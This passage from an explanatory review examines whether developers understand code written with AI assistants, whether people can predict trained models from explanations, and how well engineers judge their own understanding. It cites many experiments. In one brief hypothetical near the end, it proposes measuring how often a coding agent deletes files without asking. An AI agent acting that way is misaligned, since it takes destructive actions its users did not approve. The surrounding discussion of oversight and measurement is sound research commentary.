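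On a 27-point scale, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average than the group without AI (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% gap, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median developer without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people how Trio works. They didn't vary the number of errors, so this is a guess, but it fits reports from five of Oertel and colleagues' participants, who said they knew where to look for faults because of mistakes they had made earlier while programming. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the Trio study, argues that people will need debugging skills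 to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high.

The quiz covered Trio in general, not the code each person had submitted. Someone could fail the quiz but know their own 20 lines well, or learn a lot about Trio from writing a program but forget how they wrote it.

### Studies that found no loss

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to part of a web application with about 3,800 lines of code. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot. But they scored about the same on comprehension tests after working with Copilot as after working without it (p = 0.59), and those whose work improved most did not gain significantly more understanding.

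This is weaker evidence that Copilot is harmless than it seems. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so practice with the application and the test could have hidden a loss of understanding. Tiredness would have had the opposite effect, and a study of 15 people can't separate the two.

Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) also found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI, according to Oertel and colleagues. With only 21 participants, they could have missed a loss as large as the one Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured. Some participants who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had its help, and struggled to show comprehension or apply what they had done to a new task. Average comprehension can stay the same if some people use AI to understand more while others use it to avoid understanding.

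Borg and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, with 151 participants, in which developers took over code that other people had written, some of it with AI assistants. According to Martin-Lopez and colleagues' summary, there were no consistent signs that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. This can be true alongside the other results it seems to contradict, because the experiment did not examine whether the people who had produced the code understood it. A colleague who inherits a payment module starts out not knowing the code, whether a person or an agent wrote it. But if an agent wrote it, the developer who requested it may also know it less well, and so be less able to answer the colleague's questions.

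### What people did with the AI

Averages hide large differences between people who used the same tool. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their AI group and sorted most of them into six patterns of use. The four people who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Four others who began by asking questions and ended up delegating the work scored 35%. Another four, who repeatedly asked the assistant to find or check for errors, were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored 24%.

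People who followed the other patterns scored much better. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They scored 65% and took 22 minutes on average. Three asked for explanations along with code and scored 68%. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. Until the code was finished, their approach looked almost the same as full delegation. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so the benefit did not come from handling the code more slowly.

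These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious. The website study has the same problem. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored 0.78 on average, and those who let changes through without reviewing them scored 0.62, but the file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the quiz at the start. Their average was still lower than that of the students who wrote their own code.

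Similar patterns recur across the experiments. In Oertel and colleagues' data, people took longer to find faults when more of their final program came from the model, and when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Among Qiao and colleagues' graduate students, those with higher comprehension went back to look at code after writing about 4.7 times as often as the others. These findings don't prove that a developer who changed her habits would understand more. Researchers would have to assign the habits at random to test that.

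In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) asked ten developers, with an average of 6.5 years of professional experience, to extend a golf competition application they had never seen before. The application had about 67,000 lines of code. The developers used Copilot, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had up to two and a quarter hours to build a series of forms for setting up a tournament. The forms had to pass 136 automated tests. After each task, the developers explained their process and how their solution worked. The researchers graded the explanations of the first two tasks against the code each person had submitted, out of a total of 14 points.

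Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the group for both tests passed and understanding. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests, near the top of the group, but scored zero for understanding and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." This developer asked the agent to check its own work in almost 30% of prompts. The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 out of 14 for understanding. Up to six of the 14 points rewarded a coherent account of the process, so a score of 10 is harder to interpret than a zero and does not guarantee a thorough grasp of the code.

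The four developers who did well on both measures spent only 1.5% of their time reading source code. They watched the agent work for about a quarter of the session and spent more time than the others checking the running application. This approach is enough to explain how a form saves its data, but the interviews did not test whether it is enough to find a fault that the running application doesn't show, such as the late bank response that charges a customer twice.

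### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | People | AI tool | What they had to understand | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *(Im)Paired Programming* | 54 students | Agent, compared with a syntax chatbot | Their own new website | Large loss on questions, none on the extension | No group without AI |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Chat | Their own short methods | 80% of faults found, against 88.5% in self-written code | Memory helped |
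| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69, mostly students | Any, including Copilot | Their own new code, open in front of them | About 6 points lower | Unclear for professionals |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Chat | A new library | 4.15 points lower out of 27 | Did not test their own code |
| Qiao and colleagues, *Faster but Not Wiser* | 15 graduate students | Copilot | An existing application | No difference | AI always came second |
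| Qiao and colleagues, *Beyond the Prompt* | 10 experienced developers | Copilot as an agent | Their changes to a large application | Tests and explanations split for two people | No group without AI |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | AI assistance | Code comprehension and transfer tasks | No major difference | Small sample |
| Borg and colleagues | 151 | AI assistants | Code that someone else wrote | No consistent harm | Did not test the original authors |

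Authorship probably explains much of the pattern. People come to understand a program partly by writing it, so they understand less of it when AI writes some of the code. This matters less when somebody else wrote most of the application, as in *Faster but Not Wiser*, and Copilot might even help people find the relevant files. The students' exploratory results hinted at this. Those whose performance improved most seemed to get better at knowing where to make changes but worse at explaining how the code worked, though neither association was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

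The form of the test also affects the results. Closed-book questions about names and snippets favour people who typed the code themselves, while open-book questions let others catch up by reading it. An engineer woken at night to fix failing payments is in a situation between the two, because she can open the code but has little time to read it.

The studies also differ in how much of the work the AI did. Oertel and colleagues' participants asked a chat model for one method at a time, and it regularly failed one of the three tasks on its first attempt, so they had to examine its answer. Aider could write most of a game from a copied list of requirements, and 25 of its 27 users pasted in requirements at some point. The amount of work the AI did would also explain why Martin-Lopez and colleagues saw the steepest drop on the task where AI was most useful.

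If that is right, better models should widen the gap. Shen and Tamkin expect this because their participants learned from working out what to ask, and an agent requires fewer questions. Oertel and colleagues think better models could also narrow it, since a stronger model might write code closer to what the developer expected. Eight of their participants, mostly novices, blamed their poorer understanding on generated code that used unfamiliar functions or was needlessly complicated. The students in the website study likewise understood shorter programs better. The experiments used models from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody has repeated one with a newer agent to see whether the gap widens or narrows.

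Most of the participants in the experiments on people's own code were students. They know less than professionals, which may make generated code harder for them to follow. They also have less at stake, because none of them would have to maintain zic-zac-zoe. A developer who expects to be responsible for a module may read it more carefully, but she may also have less time for it if she has other modules to review.

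### Large systems and long periods

The experiments provide little evidence about the systems companies run. Most participants wrote or changed a few dozen to a few hundred lines. Only the golf application approached the size of a commercial product, and the ten developers who worked on it had to explain only their own changes. None of the tests of people's own code covered how its parts fit into a larger architecture or which other parts a change would affect. A small loss of understanding in one method could add up over hundreds of modules, or it could matter less in a large system because nobody knows every line of one anyway.

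All of these tests took place in the same session as the programming, usually within minutes, when programmers still remembered their code well. After a year, a developer who wrote a payment module by hand may have forgotten most of it, and her advantage over a colleague who used an agent may have shrunk or vanished. Or she may relearn it faster because she once worked out the design. Krüger and Hebig (2020) asked developers about systems they had worked on earlier, but this was before coding agents. Martin-Lopez and colleagues propose testing whether people find it easier to return to their old code if they wrote it without AI.

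Such a test would also have to account for repeated delegation. A developer who skips the details of one module can still rely on her knowledge of the rest of the system, but one who has delegated every module for two years may not have that knowledge, and a single afternoon in a laboratory cannot reproduce two years of delegation.

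## Can people predict what a trained AI model will do?

Tests of code comprehension need readable code, and a trained model has little of it. Suppose the online shop trains a neural network on past orders to decide whether to approve a new order or hold it for a fraud check. Ordinary software trains and runs the network, but the network's decisions depend on thousands or millions of numbers set during training. No line of code contains a rule such as "hold large orders to new addresses", so the shop's fraud analyst can't find a line that explains why an order was held. She can still try to predict what the model will do with the next order.

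A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The two standard tests of simulatability come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) adapted both tests to find out which explanations of a model help people predict its behaviour.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

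In forward simulation, the analyst sees an order *x*, with its value, delivery address and so on. The model's output is *y* = *f*(*x*), either "approve" or "hold", and the analyst's guess is *g*. Over a set of orders, her accuracy is

A = (number of orders for which *g* = *y*) ÷ (number of orders).

She has to match the model, not the truth. If the model approves a thief's order, the right guess is "approve".

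In counterfactual simulation, the analyst knows an input *x* and the model's output *f*(*x*), sees an altered input *x′*, and predicts *f*(*x′*). For example, she might know that the model held a large order to a new address, and predict whether it would have held the same order to an address the customer had used before. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that people look for the edit themselves, such as one that turns "hold" into "approve". Hase and Bansal supplied the edits instead, because it is easier to collect many answers that way. Finding an edit is usually harder than predicting the effect of one, since people can't do it by guessing between "hold" and "approve".

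To measure whether an explanation helps, researchers compare accuracy without it (A₁) and with it (A₂). The gain is Δ = A₂ − A₁.

Suppose the analyst predicts 20 orders, of which the model approved ten and held ten. She gets 12 right before reading an explanation of the model and 15 right afterwards, so her gain is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. But she could expect to get ten right by flipping a coin. If *c* is the accuracy of someone who only guesses, the corrected score is

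K = (A − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

With *c* = 0.5, her score rises from 0.20 to 0.50, a corrected gain of 0.30. She would get these scores if she first knew the answers for four orders and guessed half of the other 16 correctly, then later knew ten and guessed half of the other ten correctly. Real people also have hunches, so the correction is crude. Twenty orders is also a very small sample. If people guessed every answer, about a quarter of them would get 12 or more right, and about 2% would get 15 or more.

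The value of *c* depends on the mix of orders. If the model approves 95 orders in 100, someone who always predicts "approve" will be 95% accurate without knowing anything else about the model.

### Which explanations helped in 2020

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted two neural networks. One judged whether a film review was positive, and the other judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students received one of five kinds of explanation:

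- **LIME** approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum, and lists the features with their weights.
- **Anchor** gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same answer.
- **Decision Boundary** changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- **Prototype** shows the most similar case among a set of typical ones that the model itself uses to decide.
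- **Composite** combines the other four.

Hase and Bansal removed several ways that people in earlier experiments could score well without understanding the model. An explanation can reveal the model's output for the input it explains, so students had to predict the model's outputs on different inputs. They first made predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which provided a baseline. In the forward test, the networks were wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who judged the reviews for herself would do no better than chance. Students also had to make a prediction for every input, including the hard ones.

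Before seeing explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME improved predictions about incomes by 11 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 20. Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, with a range of about 1 to 18. No other method clearly helped, and neither did combining methods, but the ranges were wide, so some of the other methods may have helped undetected. The two improvements are tentative because they come from 20 comparisons on overlapping data, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if the methods had no effect.

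In one failure, a network had judged a review of a "bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. When the review was altered to say "teary" instead, along with other changes, the network judged it negative. Anchor's condition covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it didn't help predict the network's judgment of a review without that word. Across all the methods, seven of 13 predictions for this review were right.

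The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system made its decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 user studies, similarly found that explanations made people feel they understood models better, but had mixed effects on tests of whether they did.

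### Placebo explanations

A more direct way to check ratings is to give some people an explanation that tells them nothing new. Shymanski, Brue and Sen did this with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). During practice, a computer recommended moves when people made mistakes. One group got real explanations, such as that the move attacked the king and rook at once with a pawn. A second group got placebos, such as that the move was the most advantageous, which they already knew because the computer had recommended it. A third group got no explanation. Everyone then solved puzzles without help.

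The researchers gave higher scores for solving each puzzle in fewer moves and less time. Among the 70 people whose test attempts they kept, those who received real explanations scored 0.129 on average, against 0.102 for the placebo group (p = 0.024). The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. But neither group's score differed significantly from that of people who received no explanation (0.110), so the experiment is better evidence against relying on ratings than for the usefulness of explanations.

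A second experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), had 189 people choose the best age at which someone should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. A calculator supplied the right answers. A real explanation might be that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A placebo only repeated that the recommended age paid the most. On the test, people were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after none. The difference between real explanations and placebos was significant, both in these errors and in the bonuses people earned for accuracy.

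Again, no rating differed significantly between the two explanation groups. This doesn't prove that people found the explanations equally good, and the researchers could show equivalence only for satisfaction with the computer assistant. The ratings were still somewhat informative, because people who felt better prepared by the practice tended to make smaller errors. But a company that chose between these explanations based on user satisfaction could easily have chosen the placebo.

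Both experiments measured how well people learned a task, which is not quite the same as how well they can predict what a trained model will do. The calculator was right by definition, so anyone who already knew how pensions work could match its answers. A fraud-detection model makes mistakes, and the analyst has to predict those too.

### Does it matter if the explanation is accurate?

Placebos contain no information about the system, but explanations of real models are more often partly right and partly wrong. Developers of explanation methods usually compete on how closely their explanations match the model. Baer and colleagues tested whether the closeness of the match matters to people in their preregistered experiment with curves and heatmaps. They made up the simulated AI's rule, so they knew exactly where each heatmap should be. For three of the four groups, they moved it partly off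 target.

| Overlap between heatmap and the right stretch | People | Average accuracy | Corrected for guessing | People who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 38% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 25% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 9% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. It did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, probably because it could hardly fall any further. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, but a developer improving a fairly good explanation method would want to know about that range.

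With a fully accurate heatmap, some people did very well and others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 test curves right. So worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all. Because every group had a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether the bad ones misled people or just didn't help.

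In the 100% group, many people who predicted accurately could not state the rule. Most of those who could state it also predicted well, with 12 of the 14 who named the right feature getting at least 16 curves right. At 85% overlap, only eight of the 17 who named it reached that score.

The form of an explanation matters too. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how neural networks would use six attributes to classify wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or not. One group saw weights to multiply by the attributes and add up. Another saw rules as a decision tree, where each branch depends on whether an attribute is above a threshold. A third saw a mixture of the two. People could see the explanation in only some of the 40 trials where they predicted the network's output.

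No one form of explanation was best for both the mushroom model and the wine model. People correctly predicted the models' outputs for 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines when they could see the rules, but only 63.9% of each when the rules were hidden. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to accuracy, and people who had learned the weights were right about 72.3% of wines from memory. Weights worked less well for mushrooms, where people who could see them were right only 65.6% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the mushroom data, in which the effects of the attributes don't simply add up.

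The trials with the explanation hidden are better evidence of understanding. Both kinds of explanation agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so someone who could see the tree could score 90% by following it mechanically and remember nothing about the network afterwards.

People then had to change one attribute so that the network changed its answer, a task Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed. They found this harder. For wines, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials after learning weights and 26.8% after learning rules. For mushrooms, whether they learned weights or rules made no significant difference. The researchers had excluded 300 others who failed a comprehension check on the interface and explanations, so the participants were a select group.

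### Predicting language models

Wine and mushroom classifiers are tiny compared with the language models that write code. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to ask about a sports car. The volunteers guessed first without help and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

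The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had altered the question, although the paper's abstract describes consistent improvements. The overall gain in accuracy could be chance, and even if it is real, it is small compared with the rise in confidence.

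When the altered question reversed an assumption in the original, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them. Both rates are worse than a coin flip, which suggests that people had a mistaken idea of how GPT-4 handles such questions. Judging by their written reasons, explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also settled the altered question. Otherwise, a persuasive detail could lead someone to abandon a correct guess.

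Most other recent studies use AI models as the predictors, which is cheaper. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers improved such predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for three small language models that answered questions about a passage of text. GPT-5-mini made the predictions, and the table gives the range of gains across the three models.

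| Explanation given to the AI predictor | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model to be more fluent | 1.7 to 2.4 |
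| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its benefit had little to do with the particular model. Reading Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. So roughly three quarters of the gain seems to have come from help with the passage and the question. A person could benefit in the same way. If GPT-4 explains why a cheetah can't outrun a car, a reader learns about cheetahs and can then guess what any competent model would say.

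It is also unclear whether results from AI predictors apply to people. In Hong and Roth's experiment with volunteers, an AI judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would agree 50% of the time. An AI predictor can show that an explanation contains useful information, but finding out whether engineers can use that information requires testing engineers.

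### What a good score can miss

The analyst may predict the model's decisions well on ordinary orders and be wrong about the few that matter. Suppose the fraud model always approves orders paid for with a certain kind of gift card, and one order in 1,000 uses such a card. A test with 20 random orders has about a 2% chance of including one. The shop would need to test about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance. Even then, a single miss would hardly change the analyst's average score. Testers can add more of the rare cases, as Hase and Bansal did with the networks' mistakes, and report the score on them separately. But they can only do this for cases they already know about. None of the experiments above measured whether people could foresee a model's rare failures.

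The analyst can also predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose she notices that the model holds orders from new customers, but the model is actually reacting to an email provider that most of them use. Her predictions will be good until customers switch providers. This matters because people most need to understand a model when new orders differ from past ones. A counterfactual test that changed only the email address could expose her mistake, but someone would have to think of trying it.

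Predictions are easy to score when a model answers yes or no, but harder when it writes at length, because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) handles this by counting how often one chosen behaviour occurs. In one example, Google's model Gemma-3-27B explained a short animation script and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. A predictor has to say whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

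Karvonen and colleagues gave this test to AI predictors, and three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve their predictions. The same format would work for people. It would show what an engineer expects the model to do before she runs the edited prompt, although the researchers note that anyone with access to the model could just run it.

To keep the scoring clean, the researchers left out edits with middling effects and tried to filter out behaviour that changes for no apparent reason, such as when a slight rewording changes a character's name from Sarah to Anna. Someone could therefore pass the test and still be unable to predict much of what the model writes.

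Coding agents are even harder to predict, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones and the same request can lead to different sequences of actions. A tester could ask the developer how often an agent will run the existing tests before it edits the payment module, or how often it will delete a file without asking, and compare her estimates with repeated runs. This would show whether she can predict those particular actions, but someone has to choose which actions to ask about. A team that didn't think about late bank responses when it requested the module is unlikely to include them in the test.

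## Can engineers judge their own understanding?

Instead of testing the developer, the shop could ask her how well she understands the payment module. She can answer in seconds, nobody has to write an answer key, and the shop can repeat the question every month. But her answer is useful only if it depends on what she knows, and in many experiments people have rated their understanding higher than they could justify.

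### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people believe they know how a zipper works until they try to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil measured it. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

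The ratings fell, by about 0.49 standard deviations in two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average first rating would be higher than about 69% of the later ones. The effect is moderate and seems reliable. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

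People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than that of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that the illusion was absent for procedures. One likely reason for the difference is that people can quickly check whether they know a capital by trying to name it. With a mechanism, they may recognise the parts and the general purpose and mistake this for knowing how the parts interact. The developer knows that the module retries failed payments, and she may feel that she also knows what it does when the bank responds late.

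Silk-Eglit and Kurtz object that the rating question was ambiguous, because people could interpret it as being about what a device does or how it works. Someone who first rated her ability to use a zipper and later her ability to explain one would give a lower second rating without having discovered any gap in her understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes the same confusion. A person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, and doesn't care about radio waves. When researchers asked explicitly about the mechanism, people rated their understanding lower. So part of the illusion comes from the question's wording, which researchers can change.

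In later experiments, people who explained one thing, such as how a zipper works, also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Trying to explain something may make people more cautious in general. If the developer lowers her rating after explaining the module, the drop alone doesn't show which part of it she fails to understand.

### Expertise can make it worse

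How well engineers judge their own technical knowledge may depend on the topic. Fisher and Keil (2016) found in *The Curse of Expertise* that people with more education accurately judged their ability to explain familiar topics, but overrated it for topics related to their own college major. In Gaviria and Corredor's examples, such a person might overrate her understanding of object-oriented programming, a standard way of organising code, but not of how WiFi works.

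Fisher and Keil's explanation is that people do not notice how much detail they have forgotten. This matters for anyone who maintains software for years. A developer who studied the payment module closely in spring could rate her understanding of it just as highly in winter, when she remembers only the outline. An engineer who uses her knowledge every week probably forgets less than a graduate after leaving university, so the effect may be smaller at work.

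The developer may also feel that she ought to understand a module she is responsible for. In earlier experiments by Gaviria and Corredor, people overrated their knowledge more when they thought they should know about the topic. But the effect did not reappear in their 2024 experiment, in which 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history. So it is unclear whether making someone responsible for a system inflates her ratings of her own understanding.

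### Programmers judging AI's work

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, could judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. These assertions checked a function's result. Some researchers hope that developers will be able to review short checks like these instead of reading all the code an AI writes.

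Each programmer saw ten functions, each with one assertion, and had to decide whether the assertion was right. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned a single 1, but the faulty assertion included the repeat, so it required two 1s and would have raised an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function accepted it.

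Across all 26 functions in the study, programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but their confidence did not indicate which judgments to check. It averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether they had judged it accurately or not. Time was more informative, since programmers spent an average of 123 seconds when they rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 when they accepted one.

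Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Programmers were right 54% of the time when the comment left out part of what the assertion checked, compared with 63% without a comment, but only the difference between incomplete and exact comments was statistically significant. Incomplete comments also raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, much as GPT-4's explanations did for Hong and Roth's volunteers.

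Kaufman and Murali found no sign that more experienced programmers were more accurate. Their results are limited as evidence about self-knowledge, because the programmers judged somebody else's one-line checks of short functions in a single sitting, and most of the material came from GPT-3.5, which was already old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this would not help people notice the ones that remain.

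### Speed, and confidence from AI answers

A better-known misjudgment concerns speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated a 20% cut, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

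The developers' overall impression contradicted the times they had recorded for each task. This suggests that people report specific events more accurately than they summarize them. AI's effect was also hard to estimate because no developer did the same task both with and without it.

*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) treats the gap as a sign of the false confidence that writers on lost understanding have predicted, but acknowledges that the trial did not measure comprehension. The inference is weak, because an engineer can misjudge how fast she worked and still fully understand what she built.

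The slowdown finding is also out of date. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation behind the trial, ran a larger follow-up with newer tools. Returning developers needed about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably does speed developers up now, but it can't say by how much, because many developers were unwilling to take on work without AI. A developer who now believes that AI makes her faster may well be right, but only because the tools have improved, which doesn't mean she has become a better judge of her own work.

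Shaw and Nave (2026) studied something closer to understanding, which they call cognitive surrender. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes it as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, using neither intuition nor deliberate reasoning. She contrasts it with handing a limited job to a tool, such as spell-checking. According to Storey, Shaw and Nave found that people who do this become more confident even when the AI is wrong. She infers that software teams will overestimate how well they understand systems that AI helped them build. That is plausible, but the finding doesn't establish it, because people can be sure of an answer without believing they understand a system.

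*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people who use search engines and AI may also feel that they know whatever they can easily look up. This feeling is partly justified for a developer who always has an agent at hand, because she can usually get the answer. But it is misplaced when the agent is wrong or unavailable, or when she doesn't realise she needs to ask.

Few studies test engineers directly, and none of those covered here had engineers rate their understanding of a system they were responsible for, explain it and then rate it again. The closest are experiments on people's own AI-assisted code, and their results are mixed. Many of Oertel and colleagues' participants did not notice that they understood generated code less well, but self-ratings in *(Im)Paired Programming* tended to track test scores.

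### Asking a better question

The shop can ask the developer about a particular mechanism, such as what happens between a declined card and the second attempt, rather than "How well do you understand the payment module?" The specific question makes her less likely to answer a different one, such as how well she can use the module.

It can also ask her to write the explanation before she rates her understanding. She should write it without the agent, since Storey warns that explanations written by AI can replace understanding with the appearance of it. If she gets stuck explaining the late bank response, she will probably take this into account in her rating. The method takes perhaps ten minutes instead of ten seconds, but it produces an explanation that a colleague can check.

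Someone else has to check an engineer's explanation, because a person who writes a shallow one may think it complete. Rozenblit and Keil could give their participants an expert's account to compare with their own, but there may be no expert on a module that an agent wrote. A colleague would first have to work out what the module does, or have the agent describe it and then run the code to confirm the description.

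### A worked example of calibration

The shop can also ask engineers how confident they are in each test answer. A person is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right. For example, about 90% of the answers she is 90% sure of should be correct. Kaufman and Murali's scale can't measure this precisely, because a 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability.

Suppose the developer answers 20 yes-or-no questions about the payment module and says how likely each answer is to be right, using only two confidence levels for simplicity.

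| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Her average confidence is 75% and she is right 65% of the time, so she is overconfident by 10 percentage points. All of the excess comes from the answers she felt sure about. A common way to score such answers is the Brier score,

B = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is her stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. For the developer,

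B = (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 20 = 0.245.

She got 13 answers right but scored barely better than someone who claims to know nothing. If she had said 70% instead of 90% on the first ten questions, her score would have been 0.225. About half of her total penalty comes from the three answers she was sure of and got wrong, so the shop should look at those first. If one of them was that the module can't charge a customer twice, she would have had no reason to check it.

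Calibration alone does not measure understanding. Someone who guesses every answer, says 50% each time and gets ten of the twenty right is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the module, so the shop also has to look at the share of right answers. Twenty questions are also too few for a firm verdict. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 90% confidence would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. If the shop picks out its lowest scorers, some will look overconfident because they were unlucky that day. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves, to this kind of chance.

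### What cheap ratings are good for

Self-ratings are still useful, because a team with hundreds of modules cannot write a test for every one. Even Kaufman and Murali's programmers had some insight. Their ratings of how completely a correct assertion covered a function's behaviour rose slightly with the number of bugs it could detect (correlation 0.18). METR found that developers' reports of their own speed-ups can be quite unreliable, but it still expects carefully chosen survey questions to produce useful signals.

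A low self-rating is probably more informative than a high one. An engineer has little reason to say she doesn't understand her own module unless it's true, so her team can act on a low rating without testing her. A high rating might mean that she knows the module well, that she has forgotten the details, or that she has never tried to explain it.

Changes in self-ratings over time could be informative even if everyone overrates themselves, as long as they do so by about the same amount each month. If a team's average falls from 6 to 4 after it starts using an agent, something has probably changed. But if AI also makes people more confident, as Shaw and Nave's finding suggests, the average could stay at 6 while understanding declines. To detect this, the shop could test a few randomly chosen engineers each time it collects ratings and check whether scores and ratings still rise and fall together.

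## How can a whole team's understanding be measured?

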